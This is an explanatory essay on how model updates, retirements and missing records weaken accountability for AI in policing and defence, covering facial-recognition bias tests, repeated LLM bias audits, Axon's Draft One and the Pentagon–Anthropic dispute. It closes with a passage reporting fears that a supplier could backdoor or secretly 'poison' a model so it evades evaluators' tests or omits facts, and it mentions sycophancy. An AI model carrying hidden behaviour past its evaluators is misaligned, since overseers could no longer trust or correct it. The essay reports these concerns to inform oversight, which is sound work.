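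Officers would probably notice 100 false alerts on the first day. They would be much slower to notice missed matches. If the new algorithm tends to give lower scores, genuine matches will fall below the old threshold and produce no alert for anyone to investigate.

### The tests of the UK police database

In December 2025 the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the Cognitec algorithm. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched a test database of about 180,000 custody photographs 3,513 times for people who were in it and 3,914 times for people who were not.

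With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The table shows the results at five thresholds, with false-positive rates in the last five columns.

| Threshold | Right person found | All | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
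| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds fewer than one extra person in a hundred but multiplies false positives by twelve. At 0.80, the false-positive rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women, and it was higher for people under 42 than for older people.

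Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false positives were almost 100 times more frequent for Black women than for White women at certain settings. That ratio is very imprecise, because White women made up about a fifth of the volunteers and their 0.1% rate corresponds to roughly one false match. But the laboratory found that the difference between White people and the other two groups was far too large to be due to chance.

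A higher threshold reduces false positives for every group, but it does not make the algorithm equally accurate for each. At 0.90 the algorithm produced no false positives, but the difference between groups shifted to missed matches. It found 98% of the Asian people it should have found, 91% of the White people and 87% of the Black people.

A false match puts the person whose photograph is in the database at risk, not the stranger in the security footage. Most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the footage, so who is at risk also depends on whose images police submit. The laboratory found that this could affect the make-up of the candidate list more than the algorithm's bias did.

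Real searches probably produce worse results than the test did. The national database holds about 19 million photographs, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. The volunteers' pictures were generally good, whereas police often have only a poor still from a security camera. However, the laboratory did not test the officers who review the candidates, and they should catch some of the mistakes.

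### A higher threshold, then a lower one

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the results. Wilding and Boffey saw documents that help explain why the National Police Chiefs' Council reversed its increase in the threshold so quickly that autumn. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches returning a potential match from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

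These figures do not show how many useful leads the forces lost. On the laboratory's good photographs, raising the setting from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only 7 in 100 of the right matches. A similar loss in police searches would suggest that most of the missing candidates were wrong, but a genuine match in a blurred image may get a low score, so the forces may have lost many right ones too. Finding out would have required counting how many candidates at each setting turned out to be the right person, and forces often lacked such records.

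The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the system now uses. But according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests, when the person is in the database, the algorithm finds them in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's results, the algorithm reaches that rate only at a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. If both figures are right, police are using a threshold at which the differences between groups are large.

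Each change of threshold also changed what operators could infer from a search result. At the higher setting, a candidate was more likely to be the right person, but an empty result was weaker evidence that the person was not in the database, because the system left out more genuine matches. Lowering the threshold reversed both effects. The council informed chief constables of the changes, Biometric Update reports, but operators needed to know about them too.

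The police made this change themselves by adjusting a setting. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, policing minister Jones (2026) explained that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on the council's behalf. The police therefore knew about the change and who had made it, and could reverse it within weeks. A force whose provider quietly changes a hosted model may have none of these advantages.

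Emily Keaney, deputy commissioner at the UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said on 5 December 2025 that her office had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), she called this disappointing because the office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police.

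### The replacement

The national database still uses Cognitec's algorithm. The Home Office has chosen a replacement from the French company Idemia, which it at first expected to introduce in 2026. In November 2026 it planned to make the new algorithm available to police in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

The delay shows why refusing updates isn't safe either, since a system that stays the same keeps its faults. The database uses version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, though Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* gives the current version as 5.9. Cognitec says that upgrades since 5.5 have improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias, but the laboratory tested only 5.5, so this is just the vendor's claim.

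Updating a system does not necessarily remove its biases. Wilding and Boffey reported that after a 2021 upgrade, the database's search algorithm produced seven times as many correct matches in Home Office tests, but it also produced more false positives for women than for men.

Idemia's algorithm did much better than Cognitec's on the same test images. At thresholds from 3052 to 3981, it found every person who was in the database and returned no false positives, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Because Idemia's scores run into the thousands, nobody is likely to carry over Cognitec's threshold by accident.

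Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2010, the false-positive rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those over 41. At 7727, the algorithm found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women.

A system that scores perfectly on photographs of 401 volunteers may still make mistakes on security footage and 19 million custody images. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, similarly called the laboratory's earlier test of NEC's software "a snapshot of a single version of a single system".

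Police may also choose a different threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia tests leaves later changes to the national settings to the police, as operational policy. If the new system often returns no results, forces may press for a lower threshold, as they did in 2024. The law and independent watchdog planned in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) could make that harder.

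The Home Office relies on people to catch the remaining mistakes. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both look at a potential match, and they must find other evidence before anyone acts on it. This works only if they know how far to trust the system. In a Home Office survey of 779 users of the database, nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year, Biometric Update reports. About a third of officers did not know that a match falls short of the legal standard for evidence of identification.

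HMICFRS found that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the inspectors also found that some officers treated the scores as entirely accurate. Officers like these have not learned when to trust the system, so an update gives them nothing to relearn, and a better algorithm would give them fewer wrong matches to act on. Operators who know Cognitec's weaknesses well will have the most to relearn after an update.

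## How audits and case records stop describing the system in use

An operator can relearn a changed system by using it, but a written test report stays the same. A police force or army asked to justify its use of an AI model usually relies on audits and case records. An audit measures how the system behaves in general, for instance whether it treats ethnic groups differently, while a case record preserves what the system did in one investigation. Both can be accurate when written and of little use a year later, because the model they describe has changed or is no longer in use.

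### One audit, repeated after a year

New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, and the result can serve as evidence for up to a year. The rule makes sense only if a tool behaves much the same for that long. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested this assumption by running the same audit three times over 13 months.

The audit concerned venture capital, not policing. A language model read a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Each name suggested a gender and one of six origins, such as French, Kurdish or Han Chinese. The university was either famous (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or less well known (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). This gave 216 founders,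 and each model evaluated every founder 25 times. The study made 248,400 requests in total, across several models and three dates, with six different pitches in the last round.

The first round of the audit took place on 14 September 2025 and covered one model each from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. A year later, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired its model, and Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek-V3.1, had withdrawn it from the service used for the audit. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 the following January. A fund that had commissioned the audit would then have had three reports on models it could no longer access in the same way and a fourth on a model due to be shut down.

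The bias outlasted the models. Every model favoured founders from famous universities, including the successors and a Claude model that Facchini added in 2026. The preference appeared in all 16 runs on the original pitch. In the last round, which tested six models on six pitches, it was clear in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. This is probably because companies train their models on similar data, which reflect what human investors used to reward. Facchini does not claim that the preference is unfair, and chose it because it was large enough to follow over time.

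### What changed in the successors

The size of the preference varied a good deal, and so did its form. The study measures size with a common statistic called Cohen's d, which compares the gap between two groups with the general spread of the amounts:

d = (average for famous universities − average for the others) ÷ standard deviation

The old Mistral model gave founders from famous universities €24,084 more on average. The standard deviation of its amounts was about €106,000, so the effect size, d, was 0.23. Its successor gave them €19,691 more, but the standard deviation was only about €39,000, so d was 0.51. The preference had fallen slightly in euros, by an amount that could be chance, but had more than doubled when measured by d. An auditor who reported only one of these figures would mislead the client about the new model.

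DeepSeek's models differed even more. The old model funded founders from famous universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and the new one did so 33 points more often. Among funded founders, the gap in the amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An audit of the amounts alone would have reported that the bias had shrunk by more than two-thirds, when most of it had moved to the decision about whom to fund.

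The same thing could happen with a tool that ranks emergency calls or complaints. Suppose an audit finds that the tool gives lower urgency scores to complaints from one district. After an update, the scores are equal, but the tool now leaves more of that district's complaints off the list. If the police repeat the old test, which checks only complaints that received a score, they will wrongly conclude that the problem is gone.

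After a model is replaced, an audit that found bias still gives the next tester something to look for, but one that found little bias is less reassuring because the new model may have more. The effect size (d) for favouring female founders rose from 0.07 in the old Mistral model to 0.19 in its successor, and from 0.19 to 0.54 between the DeepSeek models. A police force that had accepted the old models because the effect was small would have had no grounds for accepting the new ones.

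### A change under the same name

GPT-4.1's results changed between the two rounds, although OpenAI had not announced any change to the model. Both rounds called the same dated snapshot and used byte-identical prompt files. The preference for famous universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37. In 2025 the model had also favoured founders with French names over those with White American names (d = 0.30), but a year later this preference had disappeared.

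The study measured nine such effects. If nothing had changed, combined differences this large would arise by chance about once in 200 attempts. A third run five weeks later gave results close to those of September 2026, so the model does not seem to vary this much all the time.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. No single effect had clearly changed under a stricter test that allows for the small number of names. In 2025 the software did not record which model had answered, and Facchini chose the hypothesis after collecting the data. The study repeated each run only once, too few times to show how much a model normally varies. Within a single run, GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for famous universities rose from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. Claude Fable 5.1's preference rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under the same name, and Facchini could not tell whether this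 was a real change or noise.

The main conclusion does not depend on GPT-4.1, because the other three audited models had been withdrawn or moved within a year. The paper also calls for caution because it is a single-author preprint, and because a preference for Harvard graduates does not show how the same models would summarise a witness statement. But when a company shuts down a model on a public service, all customers of that service lose access, so a police supplier that had built on Gemini 2.0 Flash would have faced the same deadline as an investment fund.

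An audit can stay valid much longer if the institution controls the system. For example, the National Physical Laboratory's error rates still describe the algorithm in the British police database because the police have not replaced the version the laboratory tested. If the police changed the threshold and told an inspector the new setting, she could look up the laboratory's results for it.

### How much warning customers get

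If providers gave long notice of every change, customers could arrange a new audit before the old one stopped applying. In October 2026, Facchini read the public documents of five providers and Together AI to see what notice they promise. The table compares the promises for ordinary released models with what happened to the models in the audit.

| Company | Notice promised | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
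| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large |
| Google | None stated | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still in service |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date found for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

All of these notice periods are much shorter than a year. OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for this one.

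The promises are also easy to withdraw, because they appear in online documentation that the company can edit. None of the standard contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same or that the company will announce changes to it. Google's terms let it discontinue any API at any time without liability. Anthropic's 60 days appear in its documentation but not in its commercial terms. A large government buyer may be able to negotiate better terms, but the study did not cover such private contracts. A small police force that buys a finished product from a supplier is in a weaker position, because any protection belongs to the supplier.

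Retirement notices don't cover smaller changes. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model. In July 2026 Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back into service with the same weights and a new safety filter. A buyer who had audited the model in June would have needed to test it again, at least on requests that the filter might block.

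Replacement can be even less visible. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The old name still worked, so a program using it would have kept running without an error message. Google recorded the change in its online changelog, but an auditor would have had to check there to find it. An audit of Gemini 3.7 Flash from September no longer described the model in use under that name.

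### From the safety report to the system in use

Most institutions do not commission audits of this kind and rely on the safety tests that providers publish. These tests may not describe the model that an officer uses. Showing that they do requires a chain of custody, which in court is the record of everyone who has handled a piece of physical evidence, such as a blood sample, between the crime scene and the courtroom. Without that record, a perfect laboratory result may be worthless, because nobody can show that the laboratory tested the right blood. For an AI model, the record has to connect the version that the company tested with the version that produced a given output.

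Abraham and Bucknall tried to follow this chain at nine providers. They checked whether each company's latest safety report named one exact version, whether customers could still call that version, and whether the report described the tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. They did not find a complete chain at any of the nine.

Seven of the nine companies publish numerical results of safety tests, and six compare the results of one version with those of another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 runs to more than 200 pages. But most reports refer to a model by a family name, which can cover several versions over time. Only Anthropic names a fixed version that customers can call, and some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Using the highest scores is a sensible way to estimate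 the worst that the model could do, but it does not show customers how the released version normally behaves.

Once a version is named, an outsider still has to confirm that the company is running it. A provider's service usually returns a model name with each answer, but customers have to take the company's word for it. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets an outsider trace an answer back to the safety tests of the exact system that produced it. Even an accurate name would leave out the filters and instructions around the model. In the venture-capital audit, Claude Fable 5.1 returned the same name in September and October 2026, although its results had changed.

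Each company's content rules also apply to its whole service rather than to particular model versions. If a model refused a request last spring and answers it today, a customer may be unable to find out which rules applied when it refused.

An outsider could avoid some of these problems by running new tests, but six of the nine companies have terms that may restrict this. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking, or measuring a model's performance on a fixed set of tasks. The other five, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, restrict uses that compete with their own products, in wording that could cover benchmarking. A company seems unlikely to use such a clause against a police force checking its own software, but a university researcher or an expert witness might still want a lawyer's opinion first. Anthropic enforced one of these clauses in July 2025, when it cut off OpenAI's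 access to Claude, and press reports gave benchmarking as one of the reasons.

Abraham and Bucknall also scored each company on openness about changes. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points out of 37, and the average was 16.4. Small differences between companies mean little, because one person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently. The scoring also drew only on public documents and ordinary customer access. A provider may keep a complete chain-of-custody record in its own files, which a defence ministry might obtain by contract but a defendant, a journalist or a member of parliament usually could not.

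### Following the chain for GPT-5

Suppose a detective uses a supplier's product, built on GPT-5, to summarise a long domestic violence complaint. The summary leaves out a threat to kill, and the police give the case low priority. An inspector later wants to know whether OpenAI's tests had shown any sign of this weakness.

She first has to find out which version wrote the summary. If the supplier called one of OpenAI's dated snapshots, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and kept a log, it could tell her. If it called an alias and recorded only the alias, she would have to work out from the date which version the alias pointed to at the time.

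Even if the log contains the dated name, she cannot match it to the results in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5. The report gives separate results for several categories of unsafe content, but it lists them under gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, which are names for product lines, and does not specify which dated snapshot OpenAI tested. The figures could describe the version in her log, an earlier one or a later one.

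OpenAI's report covers OpenAI's own systems, so the tests could not have included the instructions and filters that a supplier adds when building a police product around the model. OpenAI's usage rules will not help her much either, because they apply to the whole service and she cannot match an edition of the rules to the version of the model that OpenAI tested.

She could still give the complaint to the same snapshot many times and count how often the summary omits the threat. This would probably be the most useful test, and it doesn't depend on OpenAI's report. But she would need the supplier's instructions from that day, and OpenAI would still have to offer the snapshot. Investigations of police failures often begin months or years after the event, and by then the model may no longer be available. She would then have a faulty summary but no way to find out whether the fault was common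 or rare.

### How Draft One writes a police report

Draft One, Axon's report-writing product, raises the same difficulty in criminal cases, where the report may help to convict someone. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how it works. When an officer stops recording, the system uploads and transcribes the audio from her body camera. About five minutes later, she can ask for a draft. She selects one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether she made an arrest.

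Software then analyses the transcript and suggests details she might add by typing or dictating. A language model combines these notes with the transcript to produce a draft of roughly 200 to 800 words. If the department uses Axon's own records system, the model also draws on what she has already entered elsewhere in the report. The model does not process the video, so a gesture that nobody mentioned aloud will be missing unless she adds it.

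The draft has gaps in square brackets where the audio lacked a necessary fact. The officer fills these in, corrects mistakes and adds her own observations. Before she can copy or submit the whole text, she must type her name under a statement that the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". Each department can reword this standard statement.

Departments can turn on checks that the officer has read the AI-written draft. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim that a spy ring consisted of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until she removes them. Another requires her to change between 10% and 40% of the words, though moving words around also counts. These checks should catch an officer who submits drafts unread, but they are much less likely to catch one who skims, since she could delete the absurd sentences and rearrange a paragraph without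 noticing that the draft misrepresents what the suspect said.

By default, Draft One is unavailable for felonies and for any incident that led to an arrest, but a department can remove both restrictions.

### What the department keeps

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One did not save the model's original text. Once an officer copied the edited version into the department's records and closed the window, the draft disappeared. After that, the only way to establish which sentences the model had written was to ask the officer.

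Axon had chosen this arrangement. A product manager said at a panel discussion that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that an officer who uses a word processor does not have to save every draft. That comparison is fair for the officer's own revisions, but not for the first draft, which the officer did not write. EFF argued that the model's text and the officer's edited version should count as two records.

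EFF asked Axon for further clarification but had received no reply when it published. In a customer newsletter that autumn, Axon (2025) claimed that audit trails, officers' signatures and optional disclosures made the use of AI "always visible". This is true only for someone with access to the audit trail. According to the guide, a department can add a notice to each draft, but officers can delete it before they submit the report. A defence lawyer who receives only the finished report may not know to ask whether AI was used.

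Axon has since added a setting that keeps the model's original draft. According to Axon's guide, the setting was planned for December 2025 and supports new laws on the subject, including California SB 524. It is off by default and available only to US police. It saves the draft as the officer first saw it, but not the edits she made before the final version. A department can also have the system delete a draft once it has deleted the recordings the draft was based on. Where the setting is on, a lawyer who obtains the draft can compare it with the final report and see what the officer changed. This resolves much of EFF's original complaint, but it doesn't help in cases where the draft is already gone.

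Departments can also find out more easily who uses Draft One. The 2026 guide describes a usage report that covers every officer in a department. In 2025, the police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list of reports written with the product. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County found more than 3,000, but only because its reports contained a standard notice that staff could search for. Axon was keeping an internal record at the time of which reports used the product.

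The logs record the officer's name, the recordings, the type of incident and whether she dictated notes. They also show whether she changed the incident type after the system refused a request. But none of the log entries described in the guide includes the model version. Saved drafts come with "relevant metadata", but the guide doesn't specify whether this includes the version. If Axon discovered that one version tended to misquote suspects, a department would need to know which reports that version had drafted. It could make a rough list from the dates, but only if Axon told it when each version entered and left service.

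Axon has been in a better position to study the drafts. A June 2025 document describes a programme in which a language model compared Draft One's text with the reports officers finally submitted, and Axon stored the resulting assessments (Axon, 2025). Police departments could withdraw from the programme. The assessments could help Axon find common mistakes and correct them in later versions, but this would not help a defendant whose case involved an earlier version unless the company also told the police and prosecutors what it had found.

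### Why a lawyer cannot run the draft again

EFF gives the example of a man who says "yeah" throughout a conversation to show that he is listening. A model might treat this as agreement, or even as a confession. Suppose a report states that such a man admitted being in a house, and his lawyer wants to know whether the officer understood him that way or accepted the model's mistake. If the department did not save the draft, the obvious test is to run the recording through Draft One again.

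The lawyer's test would prove very little. The officer may have typed or dictated notes before the model produced its draft, and the system logs only that the notes existed, not what they said. The department may have changed its settings. The model may also give different wording each time, so the lawyer would have to run it many times to learn how often the mistake occurs.

The model has probably changed too. According to 404 Media's *Here Is What Axon’s Bodycam Report Writing AI Looks Like*, Axon announced that Draft One used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The 2026 guide does not name a model, so a lawyer could not use it to find out which model generated a particular report. The software around the model also changes. Another Axon document describes a way to fit drafts to each department's style, using rules learned from the department's past use of the product. With these rules, the same recording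 could produce a different draft a year later even if the model stayed the same.

An improvement to the model can make the experiment misleading. Suppose the old version did mistake "yeah" for a confession, and Axon has since corrected the fault. The lawyer runs the recording through the new version and gets an accurate draft with no confession. The officer now appears to have invented the confession, when she actually failed to notice the model's mistake. A new fault could mislead the court the other way, making an officer's invention look like the model's work.

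A saved draft would show whether the confession was in the model's text, but not how often that version of the model made such mistakes. The lawyer would want to know this before challenging other parts of the report. She would need the old version, its instructions, and enough of the original input to test it fairly.

Prosecutors could reply that the recording matters more than the draft, because a jury can listen to it and decide what "yeah" meant. In many cases the recording will be enough. But a report also covers things the microphone did not pick up, such as what the officer saw, and for these the court depends on her honesty and memory. Both are harder to judge when nobody knows which words were hers. An officer who lied in a report could also blame the software, and that would be hard to disprove without the draft.

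The prosecuting attorney's office for King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept police reports written with the help of AI, as EFF noted in its review of 2025. The office said it hoped the products would become reliable enough in future.

### When another agency runs the search

Reconstruction is even harder when the arresting officers did not operate the software. In July 2025 officers arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. A face-search program that draws on billions of internet photographs had picked her out. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve, according to Vagle in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*.

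Police in West Fargo later admitted "a few errors", including relying on AI tools that a partner agency had used. They did not explain exactly how the tools or their own policies had led to the arrest. Vagle adds that it is unclear how much anyone did to corroborate the match, and that the police do not know how the software reached its result.

An investigator would need the photograph that the partner agency submitted, the version of the algorithm, any threshold and the full list of candidates to examine such a match properly. If West Fargo had not asked for these at the time, it would have to rely on the other agency having kept them. Running the search again would be a poor substitute, because the company may have since updated the algorithm and added new photographs to the collection. The software might now rank someone else first, but that would not prove that it had never ranked Lipps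 first.

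## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over who controls a military model

In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, a risk to national security, partly because officials feared that the company might alter or switch off a model during a war. They had this fear even though the Pentagon is a far more powerful customer than a police department in North Dakota and can refuse to install software it has not tested. Anthropic challenged the decision in two federal courts, winning in one and losing in the other. The cases produced unusually detailed evidence about who can change a model once it is on a classified network.

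### Two limits on military use

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, models that Anthropic makes for national security work and supplies through other companies' platforms. The best public account of the dispute that followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the important facts.

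Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed some uses that its ordinary terms did not, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. These terms caused no trouble for about two years. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and identified no supply chain risk from the company before March 2026.

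In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use it for all lawful purposes. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general rule in his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, as the administration now calls the Pentagon, by requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

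At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers and would never give any of them a veto over it. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats seem contradictory, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to buy and the second that the Pentagon can't do without it.

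Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media. The company received formal notice on 4 March. The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases, one in California and one in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

### The fear of interference

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He had also been negotiating the contract with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. He added that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating a black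 box controlled by a hostile company, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

Two episodes had alarmed him. At a meeting in December, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two prohibitions. An officer in combat can hardly wait for a supplier's approval, so the Pentagon was bound to dislike the suggestion. But it concerned exceptions to a contract, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other part in operational decisions.

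In the other episode, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a company that supplies software for such operations. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the D.C. Circuit identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). It is unclear whether the executive was worried about the law, the ethics of the operation or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael did not point to anything the company had done to stop the use. Still, officials understandably did not want a supplier asking questions about a secret raid.

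### How a new version reaches a classified network

Anthropic answered the memo with sworn statements from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. They said the company loses control of a model when it hands the model over.

Anthropic first trains the model and gives it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The Pentagon and the cloud company that will host the model then test its security. They also evaluate its behaviour by giving it prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing its answers with human answers and baseline results from models. Anthropic responds to feedback and requests but does not run or supervise the evaluations. The model can be used in operations only after the Pentagon approves it.

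From then on, according to Ramasamy, the model stays the same. Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To fix a fault, Anthropic has to train a new model, which goes through the same tests and completely replaces the old one. It cannot patch the model as a software company might patch a word processor. Claude Gov includes a tool that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the tool cannot block a request or change an answer.

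The two prohibitions were therefore only promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see whether the Pentagon was keeping them.

This is very different from an ordinary hosted service, where the provider can edit a model's instructions, as xAI did with Grok late one evening. It also means that the customer decides when a new version of Claude replaces the old one, whereas OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT for the Pentagon left unclear who makes that decision.

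The evidence came from Anthropic, which had an interest in the answer, and no independent expert examined it in court. But the government did not contradict it, though it had strong reason to and was well placed to do so because the models run on its own systems. The Pentagon had begun auditing its Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

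The statements cover only what Anthropic can do. As with a police product, a contractor that builds military software around Claude might still be able to change the instructions, search tools or settings. Neither side had much reason to explore this possibility in a case about Anthropic.

### From remote control to future updates

Michael's account of the danger changed within a week. On 17 March he declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His second declaration, on 24 March, dropped this claim and discussed only the risk in updates. When both sides later asked for a final judgment, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version to make it follow the company's own moral and policy judgments.

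Lin treated these shifts as a sign that the official reasons were not the real ones. A kinder explanation is that officials changed their argument as they learned how the technology worked. The later argument is better, because a company that cannot change a model after delivery can still decide how it trains the next one.

The Pentagon did not dispute that it could refuse to install that next model. But being able to refuse protects it only if its tests reveal the problem. OpenAI missed sycophancy in GPT-4o by accident, because none of its tests measured it. A company that wanted to hide a change would presumably choose one the tests were unlikely to find. If Claude had learned to leave certain facts out of its summaries of one kind of operation, an evaluator would have to test it on that kind of operation and already know which facts belonged in the summary to notice the omission.

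Lin replied that the government had offered no evidence that its existing tests would miss such a change, though she did not rule out a hidden one. More importantly, she said the same argument applied to the Pentagon's other software suppliers, many of which could try to slip an unwanted function into an update. The government had also conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other black-box model.

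Even with better testing, the power to approve new versions would give the Pentagon only a veto. It can keep a new version off its network, but Anthropic can refuse to train one that behaves as the Pentagon would like, unless the Pentagon uses compulsion of the kind Hegseth threatened. If the Pentagon rejected a new version, it would have to keep the old one while other countries' forces moved on to newer models.

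### The ruling in California

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The law in her case, section 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a global supply chain exposed military computers to attack. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier because of the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system.

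Lin read the law as covering covert acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its two conditions openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found them unacceptable. The government argued that the company's hostile remarks in the press made sabotage more likely, but Lin saw nothing connecting a stubborn negotiating position with a plan to sabotage a model. She reasoned that the limits Congress had written into the law would mean nothing if asking awkward questions made a supplier an adversary.

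Since Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its rivals', the Pentagon's case depended on its belief that the company could no longer be trusted. The memo repeatedly cited Anthropic's public statements as evidence for this. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which violates the First Amendment. She also found that the government should have told the company about its evidence and let it reply before acting. Anthropic could then have corrected the mistake about remote access in March.

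Other facts made her doubt that officials feared sabotage. On the morning of 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael did it while negotiating with the company.

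The government also had some evidence that relations had broken down. It cited a leaked message in which Amodei told his staff that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about their new agreement was "just straight up lies". A customer might reasonably hesitate to depend on a supplier whose chief executive had accused it of lying. But the article that published the message was dated 4 March, a day after the designation, so the message could not have been a reason for the designation.

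Lin's ruling blocked only the wider ban and the official label. She did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, so it could still choose another supplier through ordinary purchasing.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had to apply a different law, section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it. MLex reported in *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) that the government told the court in early September that the two designations were "distinct agency actions" and that Lin's ruling therefore did not help Anthropic.

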